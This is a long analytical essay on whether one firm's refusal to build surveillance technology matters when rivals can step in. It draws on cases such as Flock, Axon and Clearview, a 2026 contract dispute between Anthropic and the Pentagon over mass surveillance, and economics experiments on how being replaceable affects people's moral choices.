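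A rival can replace a firm's cameras much more easily than its network. Flock lets police departments search each other's cameras. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched more than 83,000 of them across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. If a city moves 30 cameras from Flock to a smaller network, its own police can still look up cars on its streets, but officers elsewhere may not be able to until that network grows as large as Flock's. So when a dominant supplier withdraws, national surveillance may take years to recover, though local surveillance may recover within months.

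Axon also provides one of the best cases against the claim that a rival will step in. In 2019 its ethics board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and the company agreed not to. Axon was the largest American supplier, so its refusal left a large opening for competitors. Motorola Solutions, its main rival, had the technology but told the Associated Press in 2025 that it had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. For six years, face recognition on body cameras remained rare in the United States. Some states also restricted it, so Axon's refusal can't be the whole explanation.

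Axon itself ended the restraint in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that checked faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon described the test as early field research outside the United States. As with Ring, no rival had forced the company to act by taking the market, although Axon may have feared that one would.

### The chance that at least one firm builds

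Simple arithmetic partly explains these cases. Suppose ten firms could build a product and one refuses. If each of the other nine has an independent 20% chance of building it, the chance that none does is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. The chance that at least one builds it is therefore about 87%, even though any given firm probably won't.

Now suppose the refusal helps a norm form, as Axon's may have, and cuts each firm's chance of building to 5%. The chance that nobody builds is then 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63%, and the chance that somebody does falls to about 37%.

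A norm among well-known firms may not influence a start-up with no reputation to lose. If eight of the nine firms each become only 5% likely to build, but the ninth sees an opening and becomes 60% likely, the chance that at least one builds is 73%. Clearview was in the ninth firm's position, since Google's and Facebook's refusal left it a market with little competition.

Firms may also make the same choice without influencing one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new law will stop all ten firms, and that if it doesn't, each of the nine firms other than the first has a 40% chance of building the product. Each of the nine still has a 20% chance overall. If the first firm plans to build, the product has a 50% chance of appearing. If the first firm refuses, that chance falls only to 49.5%, because at least one of the others almost always builds the product when the law doesn't stop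 them.

| How the other nine firms behave | Chance of the product if the first firm goes ahead | Chance if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 20% chance | 100% | 87% |
| The refusal cuts each chance to 5% | 100% | 37% |
| The refusal cuts eight to 5% but raises one to 60% | 100% | 73% |
| A law may stop everyone; otherwise each has a 40% chance | 50% | 49.5% |

The counterfactual claim depends on whether one firm's refusal changes what the others do, and firms can hold back at the same time without influencing one another. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew within four days of one another. IBM's letter may have put pressure on the other two, or all three may have been responding to the same protests, in which case Amazon might have paused even if IBM hadn't withdrawn.

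If the 20% and 5% are chances per year, the norm raises the average wait for the first builder from a little over one year to 2.7 years, but there is still a 90% chance that somebody builds the product within five years. A norm that only makes each firm reluctant will usually delay a product rather than prevent it, unless people use the delay to pass a law. Illinois had its law nine years before Clearview launched. Congress passed no such law in the nine years between Schmidt's warning and Clearview becoming famous.

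Replacements are often smaller at first, so the chance that a rival will build the technology usually overstates how much of the original harm that rival will cause.

### The refusals nobody hears about

All these cases come from a record biased toward those where a rival stepped in. If no company had later sold face search, as Clearview did, people would have forgotten Schmidt's conference remark that Google had withheld it. Most companies don't announce the products they decide against, and a technology that nobody built has no customers, victims or lawsuits for a reporter to find.

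Suppose firms turn down 100 surveillance products and rivals build 50 of them. Suppose also that the public learns about 40 of the refusals where a rival built the product, but only 5 of those where no rival did. Anyone who studied the 45 known cases would find that a rival stepped in 89% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

In 2013 Google banned face recognition apps from Glass, its early smart glasses. A small company called FacialNetwork was developing one anyway, called NameTag, to identify strangers from their online photos. Senator Al Franken asked the company to wait until there were rules for the technology, and in 2014 it agreed to delay the launch. Google soon stopped selling Glass to consumers, and the app never caught on. Meta later used the name NameTag for its own system.

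The record can also make refusals look more successful than they were. Clearview operated for more than two years before the public heard of it, so someone studying Google's decision in 2019 might have counted that decision as a lasting success. Government suppliers have even more reason to stay quiet, and rivals may already have secretly stepped in after some refusals that look successful today. Firms can also describe a product they couldn't sell as one they chose not to sell. It would be fairer to list refusals when firms make them and check years later what became of each, but nobody seems to have done this for surveillance technology.

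## The 2026 dispute over AI and mass surveillance at the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans. This refusal is easier to study than most because it led to published contract terms, statements from both sides and several court rulings. A competitor announced a replacement deal within hours, which is consistent with the "someone else will" argument. But the Pentagon also punished Anthropic for refusing, so competition between firms was only part of the pressure on the company.

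### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in March 2025 under a policy that restricted mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That July it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). In September the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". In a court filing summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

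The demand became general policy on 9 January 2026, when the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued a new AI strategy. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. This language lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits, without further limits set by the maker. The strategy described military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future" in which "speed wins", as quoted in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

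On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms. Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

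Amodei wanted AI to help democracies defeat their autocratic adversaries, and said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. So the two sides disagreed less about the race with hostile states than about whether it justified removing a limit on surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon later that day.

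### How mass surveillance can be legal

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over someone's location history. But government lawyers have argued that buying commercially available information, such as location data from brokers, is not a search, because the agency forces nobody to hand it over and gets only what other customers can buy. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying many such records without a court order, but it never became law.

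The records can cover people's movements, web browsing and finances. Until recently, the work of analysing them limited how an agency could use them. Suppose an analyst needs eight hours to work out from purchased records where someone lives, works and worships, and whom they meet. Profiling a million people would take 4,000 analysts about a year. If an AI system could produce each profile for a dollar, the job would cost $1 million and need hardly any staff. The agency could then watch a whole city, and each purchase of records would be as lawful as before.

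This is why critics say a promise to follow the law does not prevent the main danger. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rule out collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including data bought from brokers, and the Pentagon refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*.

The law places some limits on the military. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the military can use publicly available information only for authorised national security missions, not for ordinary domestic law enforcement. But these rules mostly restrict the purpose of a search, not the number of people it covers. An agency looking for a few foreign spies has a lawful purpose, and may have a reason to buy records on everyone who lives near a naval base.

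### What each company agreed to

OpenAI published parts of its contract on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", as consistent with existing legal authorities. The word "private" left a gap, because the Pentagon's manual for intelligence work treats information that the public can buy as publicly available.

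After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March. The new text bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, conceded that the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance that AI might make possible.

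The amendment is a real improvement because it directly addresses purchased data. But it is unclear how much the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" allow. If an agency runs a million residents' records through an AI system to find one spy, it could say that it deliberately tracked only the spy. A court might reject that reading, but it may never get to review a classified programme.

Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the contract says the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance. Experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said Google must also remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use the government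 wants. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on surveillance, but warned that OpenAI had published less of its text, so other clauses might weaken that guarantee.

| | Permitted uses | Limit on watching Americans | Limit on purchased data | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's requested terms | All lawful uses except two | No mass surveillance | No bulk collection | Anthropic trains limits into each new version |
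| OpenAI, 28 February | All lawful purposes | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | None stated | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, as amended | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance | No deliberate tracking | OpenAI |
| Google, late April | Any lawful purpose | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | None reported | Google, but it must change them on request |

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It gave almost no details of the terms, as Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a July letter to the Pentagon (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

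### The Pentagon's case and OpenAI's

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not limit lawful operations, much as Karp objected to letting unelected engineers make public policy. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations, said the department did no unlawful domestic surveillance, with or without AI.

Michael also worried that Claude might stop working when soldiers needed it. He cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it on classified systems.

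Commanders need to know what a tool will do, but this is a better argument against unpredictable refusals than against a written ban on mass domestic surveillance, because a customer can read the ban before signing. If the Pentagon found the ban unacceptable, it could have bought another company's model without labelling Anthropic a security risk.

OpenAI argues that technical control protects people better than a usage policy. It says that keeping its models in the cloud, under safeguards it controls, lets it check independently that the Pentagon respects its limits, and that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It also says the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law could not loosen it. But today's laws already permit a lot of surveillance with purchased data, which is why the amendment matters.

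Outsiders can't easily judge how well these safeguards work. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A low refusal rate need not mean weak limits on surveillance, since models often refuse harmless military questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when asked that he was worried about a future dispute with the Pentagon over what was legal.

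### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each label in a different court on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other label while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

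On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her ruling struck down one label and, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

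On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. The 2018 law it applied covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do what the government needs. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the court replied that the company could still change Claude's behaviour by training each new version. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

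Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in this law meant deliberate subversion and deception, so it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's warning matters for OpenAI because the company keeps control of its safeguards and can update them. That power is much like the one the majority let the Pentagon treat as a risk. The Pentagon has so far accepted OpenAI having it, perhaps because OpenAI signed the "all lawful purposes" clause. If OpenAI ever blocks a use that the Pentagon considers lawful, it may end up in the same position as Anthropic in February.

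On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026) of the news site DefenseScoop. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet announced a decision.

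### How fast the Pentagon replaced Claude

OpenAI announced a deal within hours, but moving the work took months. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier.

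Anthropic had offered to keep supplying Claude during the handover, so its refusal did not leave the Pentagon without a model. Michael said soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He is not a neutral judge, but the Pentagon evidently found the substitutes good enough to use.

The dispute also made every supplier easier to replace. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". The Pentagon now has several models, so a company that refuses next time will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

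### What the refusal changed

If Anthropic had accepted the terms, the Pentagon could have used Claude for any lawful purpose, including analysing purchased data about Americans. Anthropic refused, so the Pentagon quickly got models from OpenAI, Google and others. OpenAI's amended terms are stricter on purchased data than those Anthropic turned down, but Google's may be no better. So the refusal may have improved the terms that some suppliers agreed with the Pentagon.

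The timing supports this. Within days of refusing to give Anthropic an explicit limit on bulk data, the Pentagon accepted a clause from OpenAI on purchased data. Public pressure may have changed its mind, or it may have thought the word "deliberate" made the clause harmless. Officials were also on better terms with OpenAI than with Anthropic, which Trump had described as full of "radical leftists".

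The refusal drew public attention to an obscure legal gap. Some ChatGPT users moved to Claude, which reached number one in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. Altman later apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Barak had hoped the publicity would raise standards, but Google accepted weaker terms two months later, despite employee protests. By then Google could point out that several competitors had already signed, and each company that accepts makes it easier for the next to say that refusing would change nothing.

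Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than its Pentagon contract was worth. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised military contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. But in March Amodei had told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). Anthropic had a reason to stress its losses in court and to play them down to customers, so neither account establishes how much business it lost.

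### A customer that punishes refusal

In the simplest version of the argument, a firm that refuses loses a contract to a rival. Anthropic faced that loss, but it also faced a government-wide ban and a label that scared off other customers. The effect of such penalties is easy to see in the assurance game, in which two firms would hold back if they trusted each other. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, except that the customer makes any firm that refuses 1 point worse off:

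| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 2, 2 | 0, 2.5 |
| A accepts | 2.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Without the penalty, each firm got 3 if both refused, so a firm that trusted its rival to refuse would refuse too. With the penalty, A does better by accepting even if it trusts B to refuse, because it then gets 2.5 by accepting and 2 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 2 by accepting and 0 by refusing.

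Competition still mattered, because punishing Anthropic was practical only if other companies would supply the Pentagon. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would have had to compromise, use weaker models or try to force one of them to comply. Nobody knows which it would have chosen. But the January instruction came from the customer and applied to all the companies. Companies that later cited one another's contracts as a reason to sign were citing contracts that resulted partly from that government demand.

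The government has since written some of this pressure into policy. A presidential memorandum of 6 June told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that the memorandum also bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens. This rule is useful against rogue officials, but it doesn't stop an authorised programme from analysing data the government has lawfully bought.

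### Which effects can be measured

The speed of replacement is fairly easy to measure, although the 90% figure comes from Michael and does not measure how well the new systems work. There are eight suppliers, but not all of them make models that compete with Claude. Anyone can compare the published contract clauses, but the parts that remain secret are harder to compare. An app store ranking shows that many people downloaded Claude in a short time, but not how many kept using it or how much they spent.

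Anthropic's financial loss could in principle be measured by taking the revenue lost from customers who left because of the label and subtracting the revenue gained from the publicity. Most of those figures are available only to the company.

The effect of Anthropic's refusal on surveillance matters most, but outsiders cannot measure it. The public doesn't know how many Americans' purchased records the Pentagon analyses with AI, or whether it would have used Claude for this if Anthropic had agreed. The number could be zero, in which case the refusal protected nobody directly but may still have set a useful limit for later. It could also be in the millions, with the Pentagon now using another company's model for the analysis. An inspector general or a congressional committee with access to classified records could count the people affected before and after the change of supplier.

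## Experiments on people who know they can be replaced

The Pentagon dispute can't show to what extent companies signed because they knew others would. Economists have run experiments to find out whether people are more willing to do harm when they know that others could do it instead. Subjects can typically take money for themselves, but if they do, a charity loses a donation or an animal dies. The researchers vary whether other people could cause the same loss.

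### Mice and markets

The best-known of these experiments, reported in *Morals and Markets* (2013), was about markets in general. Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered 124 people in Bonn a choice between taking €10 and saving the life of a healthy laboratory mouse, and 46% took the money. Other people bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split €20, and if they agreed, a mouse died. Over ten rounds, 72% of the 36 sellers accepted €10 or less at least once. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

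Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, objected that the people who chose alone had chosen only once, while the traders had ten chances to give in. They ran both versions with one round and with ten. In their experiment 404 people made decisions, and a CHF 60 donation for leprosy surgery was at stake instead of a mouse. The table shows how many gave up the donation for CHF 10 or less:

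| | One round | At least once in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

Repetition therefore explains most of the original difference. Many people refused in some rounds and gave in during others, perhaps because they felt a good choice entitled them to a worse one later.

Even if markets erode morals, we can learn little from these results about the replacement excuse. In the two-person market, either trader could save the mouse by refusing, so neither could truthfully say that someone else would have made the deal.

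### One person in a group of eight

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk and Szech, 2017; published in 2020 with Neuber as a third author) tested the excuse more directly. Falk and Szech put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Everyone chose at the same time whether to take €10, and if even one person took it, all eight mice died. In these groups, 59% took the money, compared with 46% of 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse.

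Every mouse in every group died, mostly because a group's mice survived only if all eight members refused. If people in groups had refused as often as people did alone, 54% of the time, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54⁸, or 0.7%. The excuse made individuals somewhat more selfish, but nearly all the groups would have lost their mice without it.

In Falk and Szech's model, a person takes the money if it is worth more to them than the value they place on the mice multiplied by the chance that their own choice decides the outcome. For someone who cares eight times as much about eight mice as about one, being in the group makes it easier to take the money only if they think this chance is below one in eight. The typical subject put it at about 10%, which makes the expected loss 0.8 of a mouse, not much less than the one mouse at stake when choosing alone. The true chance was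 about 0.2%, because a subject's choice decided the outcome only if all seven others refused. Most people therefore greatly overestimated how much their refusal mattered, and the excuse might have had a larger effect if they had known the odds.

People's choices closely followed these beliefs. Of the 17 people who expected everyone else to refuse, only one took the money. About 18% of those who were sure their choice made no difference still refused. Subjects stated their beliefs after choosing, so some may have been justifying themselves. But when Falk and Szech repeated the experiment with a charity, 87 outsiders with nothing to justify made similar estimates.

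In the charity version, 481 people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to help children with cancer. Among those who chose alone, 40% kept the money. Others chose in groups of eight, where one person keeping the money cancelled all eight donations. In these groups, 58% kept it when everyone chose at once, and 72% when people chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. The first person in line behaved much like someone choosing alone, but once one person had taken the money, almost everyone after them did too. Only two of the 45 groups saved their donations.

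The researchers then announced a surprise second round. Selfish choices rose by 12 to 14 percentage points in the groups and by less than one point among people choosing alone. People in the groups had just learned whether someone had cancelled the donation, so those who had refused in the first round usually knew that their refusal had achieved nothing.

### Markets where anyone can step in

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports the experiment that most resembles competition between firms. The main part had 381 subjects, of whom 300 traded in markets of five buyers and five sellers. Each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine. The first trades gave the buyer and seller up to €3.80 to share, but the last ones gave them only €0.20.

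In one market each person could trade one unit, and in another each could trade three. In both, a person who refused to trade lowered the maximum number of trades, because nobody else could use their allowance. In the third market anyone could make all 15 trades, so a refusal did not reduce the number of trades if others were willing to make them.

| | One unit each | Three units each | No personal limit |
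|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible trades made | 75.5% | 78.3% | 99% |
| Share of people who tried to make the least profitable trades | 16% | 32% | 83% |

The replacement excuse is one explanation for the third column. Another is that without limits, a few unscrupulous traders can do all the business while everyone else abstains. Ziegler and colleagues call this market selection and tested for it in two ways. First, before the market opened, they measured how much money each person wanted for cancelling a donation. Among the half who asked for more, 72% still tried to make the least profitable trades, compared with 94% of the other half. Second, they formed new markets only from people with middling scruples, who knew that the others were like them. These groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades.

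The experimenters also changed what people believed about the other traders. They showed half of 200 new subjects data from an earlier session in which most traders had tried to make a particular trade, and showed the other half data from a session in which nobody had. Among subjects who moved first, 70% of those who saw that most traders had tried the trade also tried it, compared with 44% of those who saw that nobody had.

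This is direct evidence that expecting others to go ahead can make people do so themselves, as in the assurance game. The effect came from a single piece of information about a trade worth a few cents, so it may be much weaker or stronger in an industry. An earlier version of the paper, *Morals in multi-unit markets* (2020), also found that people who had traded in these markets underestimated how much the others cared about the donations. An executive who sees rivals selling a harmful product could easily make the same mistake, since some of them may be selling it only because they expect to be replaced.

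Selection may still matter in real industries despite this result. The subjects could not choose which market to join, but an engineer who objects to surveillance can work elsewhere, leaving the work to people with fewer objections.

Unlike Bartling and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues also found that a simple market made people more selfish than choosing alone, even when both groups had the same number of rounds. Over four rounds, 89% of traders in the one-unit market cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less at least once, compared with 59% of people choosing alone. Economists therefore still disagree about whether markets in general erode morals, but there is stronger evidence that people trade more when they can be replaced.

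### Whether a social norm stops people using the excuse

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied when people use the replacement excuse. Their working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that people "do not employ" the excuse if a social norm classifies the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) more cautiously describes the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect.

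The first wording means that the excuse has no effect where there is a norm. The second means that a norm may reduce the effect, but something else could explain the data. The second, more cautious wording is easier to defend because an experiment can miss a real effect. Suppose 40 of 100 people act selfishly when nobody can replace them, and 45 of another 100 do so when somebody can. That gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real difference of five points or more. Situations with and without a clear norm may also differ in other ways that affect the results.

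The results of Ziegler and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the 2017 wording. Their subjects rated cancelling a donation in return for €1 as "somewhat socially inappropriate" on average, with about the same rating in all three markets. People in the unlimited market therefore disapproved of cancelling donations but did it anyway. Perhaps a stronger norm would have stopped them. To find out, researchers would have to vary the strength of the norm within the same market.

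If the 2017 wording were right, critics could defeat the excuse by persuading an industry that a product is wrong. Later evidence suggests that the industry's disapproval may help but is unlikely to be enough when many suppliers are ready to step in.

### Shirts, apples and flights

In *Excuse My Behavior*, a preregistered study, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested the excuse on ordinary shopping. They asked 2,414 people, representative of the German population, to choose between a cheaper product with high carbon emissions and a more expensive one with lower emissions. The pairs were ordinary and organic cotton shirts, apples from New Zealand and from Germany, and a flight and a train to Paris. The researchers carried out one choice for one in five participants. If that participant had picked the cheaper product, they received the price difference, which ranged from €0.75 for the apples to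 €25 for the flight. If they had picked the lower-emission product, the researchers paid for a matching cut in emissions.

One group saw only the products. A second also read some facts, for example that other customers could buy the shirts and that shops throw away unsold stock. A third read the same facts and the replacement excuse: the shirt already exists, and "if you don't buy it, someone else might". A fourth read the facts and a waste excuse, that the shirt might otherwise be thrown away. The final figures are in Holzmann (2026), in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*:

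| | Chose the cheap product with no text | Change with facts only | Change with replacement excuse | Change with waste excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 36% | +4.6 points | +7.2 points | +12.2 points |
| Apples | 23% | −0.8 points | +1.9 points | +8.2 points |
| Flight | 30% | +3.6 points | +6.7 points | +12.4 points |

The replacement excuse increased selfish choices of shirts and flights compared with no text, but not significantly more than the facts alone did. The gap between the excuse group and the facts-only group was about three points. A study would need several thousand people in each group to detect a gap that small reliably, and this one had about 600. The excuse may therefore add a little or nothing. People who read that other customers could buy the shirt may also have thought of the excuse themselves.

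Nobody in this experiment could be replaced, because each person's choice alone decided whether the emissions cut went ahead. The study therefore tested the effect of hearing the excuse, not of being replaceable. The waste excuse was just as untrue in the experiment but had a larger effect, and that effect was still present one to two weeks later for two of the three products. A similar excuse for surveillance is that data someone has already collected may as well be used, but none of these experiments tested it.

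Holzmann ran a separate experiment in which some buyers could actually be replaced. Buyers earned €2 for each product they bought, and each purchase reduced a donation that would have lowered emissions. Some buyers had two products to themselves, while others knew that a second buyer could buy whatever they left. The first buyers bought no more on average when someone could replace them, apparently because they didn't want to leave the second person with nothing. But total purchases rose by 0.68 products per market because the second buyers bought some of what was left. So a second buyer can undo the first buyer's restraint even if the first buyer never uses replacement as an excuse to buy more.

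Being replaceable didn't make people more supportive of regulation either. Support for a carbon price fell by five percentage points when the revenue would go into the general state budget, and did not change significantly when it would go to the participants or to environmental projects. People who face careless competitors may not conclude on their own, as Brad Smith did, that such competitors are a reason to want a law.

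### What would carry over to a firm or a software team

The most useful finding for companies is probably that the decision rule matters. Among competing firms, one willing builder is enough, as one selfish choice was in the groups of eight, but a firm can require everyone involved to agree. If a project needed the approval of eight people who would each approve it 46% of the time, independently of one another, it would go ahead only 0.2% of the time. Real approvers would probably say yes more often, partly because they might rely on someone else to object. Still, Falk and Szech sensibly advise organisations that want responsible outcomes not to let the least scrupulous member of a group decide for everyone, and to make individuals responsible.

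People's sensitivity to what others are doing probably carries over to the workplace too. An engineer who hears that three rivals are building the same feature is in much the same position as the traders who learned that most others were trading. But the traders' replacements could act at once and do exactly the same harm, while a new engineer may need months to learn the system. The excuse that someone else will do it was therefore closer to the truth in the laboratory than it usually is at work.

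The stakes were also tiny. A salary is a much stronger reason to accept than €10, but a tracking system can do far more harm than the loss of a small donation. Good pay might persuade most people whether or not anyone could replace them, and then the excuse would matter less than it did in the experiments.

The subjects were mostly strangers who made a few choices and went home. Their behaviour got worse with repetition, so the experiments may understate how much people's behaviour worsens over years in a job. But colleagues can see who refuses and ask why, and someone who refuses this year may get support from others next year. An engineer who refuses can also lose a promotion or gain a better reputation, whereas a subject who refused lost only a few euros.

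The largest difference may be that the subjects could not organise. Eight people who wanted to save their mice could not talk beforehand, promise to refuse or check that the others had kept their word. Employees can write a joint letter, bargain with management or leave together, and the group is much harder to replace than any one member. We can therefore learn little about collective refusal from these experiments.

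People in the laboratory mostly agreed on what was wrong. When Bartling and colleagues asked 62 people how others would judge taking the money instead of funding leprosy surgery, 61 expected disapproval. By contrast, many people who build licence-plate cameras think they are helping to catch murderers, so they may not need an excuse.

### What a study of engineers would need

A better test would offer working engineers several weeks of paid contract work on something many of them have doubts about, such as software that finds a person in camera footage. The researchers could use footage of volunteers and keep the finished tool out of real use. To make refusing matter, they could promise a large donation to a privacy charity and cancel it if anyone completed the work.

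They would then randomly assign engineers to different consequences of refusing:

- The work stops.
- Another engineer takes over immediately.
- Another engineer takes over after a month, and the charity keeps part of the donation.
- Another engineer might take over, but the researchers don't say how likely this is.

The first two groups would show the effect of being replaceable, and the third would show whether people value a delay. The fourth resembles most real jobs, where engineers have to guess. The researchers would have to do whatever they promised, because engineers who suspected a trick might behave differently. In *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, Abellan planned a related experiment for 2024, in which up to four buyers would get the same offer in turn until one accepted. An employer looking for someone willing to do a job works through applicants in much the same way.

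The study would also need about 240 engineers in each group, or nearly 1,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 46% to 59%, like the one among the groups with mice. Some engineers should work in existing teams, with half of those teams free to discuss the offer and refuse together. Teammates tend to behave alike, so this part would need even more people.

The researchers should measure more than whether engineers accept or refuse the work. An engineer may accept but insist on audit logs, work slowly or persuade the client to drop a feature. Independent experts should compare the finished tools without knowing which group built them. The researchers should also follow the engineers for a year or two to see how refusing affected their careers. They should ask about beliefs and norms before making the offer, so that nobody can adjust their answers to fit their choice.

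Even this study would miss people who had already left the industry or never joined it. Researchers could include them by recruiting from a general list of software engineers and recording who turns down the invitation after learning what the work is. Executives would need a separate study, since they also have to answer to investors and customers.

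## What an individual engineer owes and can change

People in these experiments could only take the money or refuse it. An engineer with doubts about a surveillance product can also argue for a safer design, ask for other work, object in public, organise colleagues or leave. Professional codes offer some guidance on what the engineer owes, and past objections by engineers, especially at Google, give some idea of what objecting achieves.

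### What the professional codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, last revised its code of ethics in 2018. Under ACM (2018), members must avoid harm and ensure that any intentional harm is "ethically justified". They must report risks they notice, and if their leaders do nothing, they may have to "blow the whistle". They should collect "only the minimum amount of personal information necessary" and not reuse data for a new purpose without the person's consent. A Flock engineer who followed these rules on data would have struggled to justify working on the company's plan to join licence-plate records to data from brokers and data breaches.

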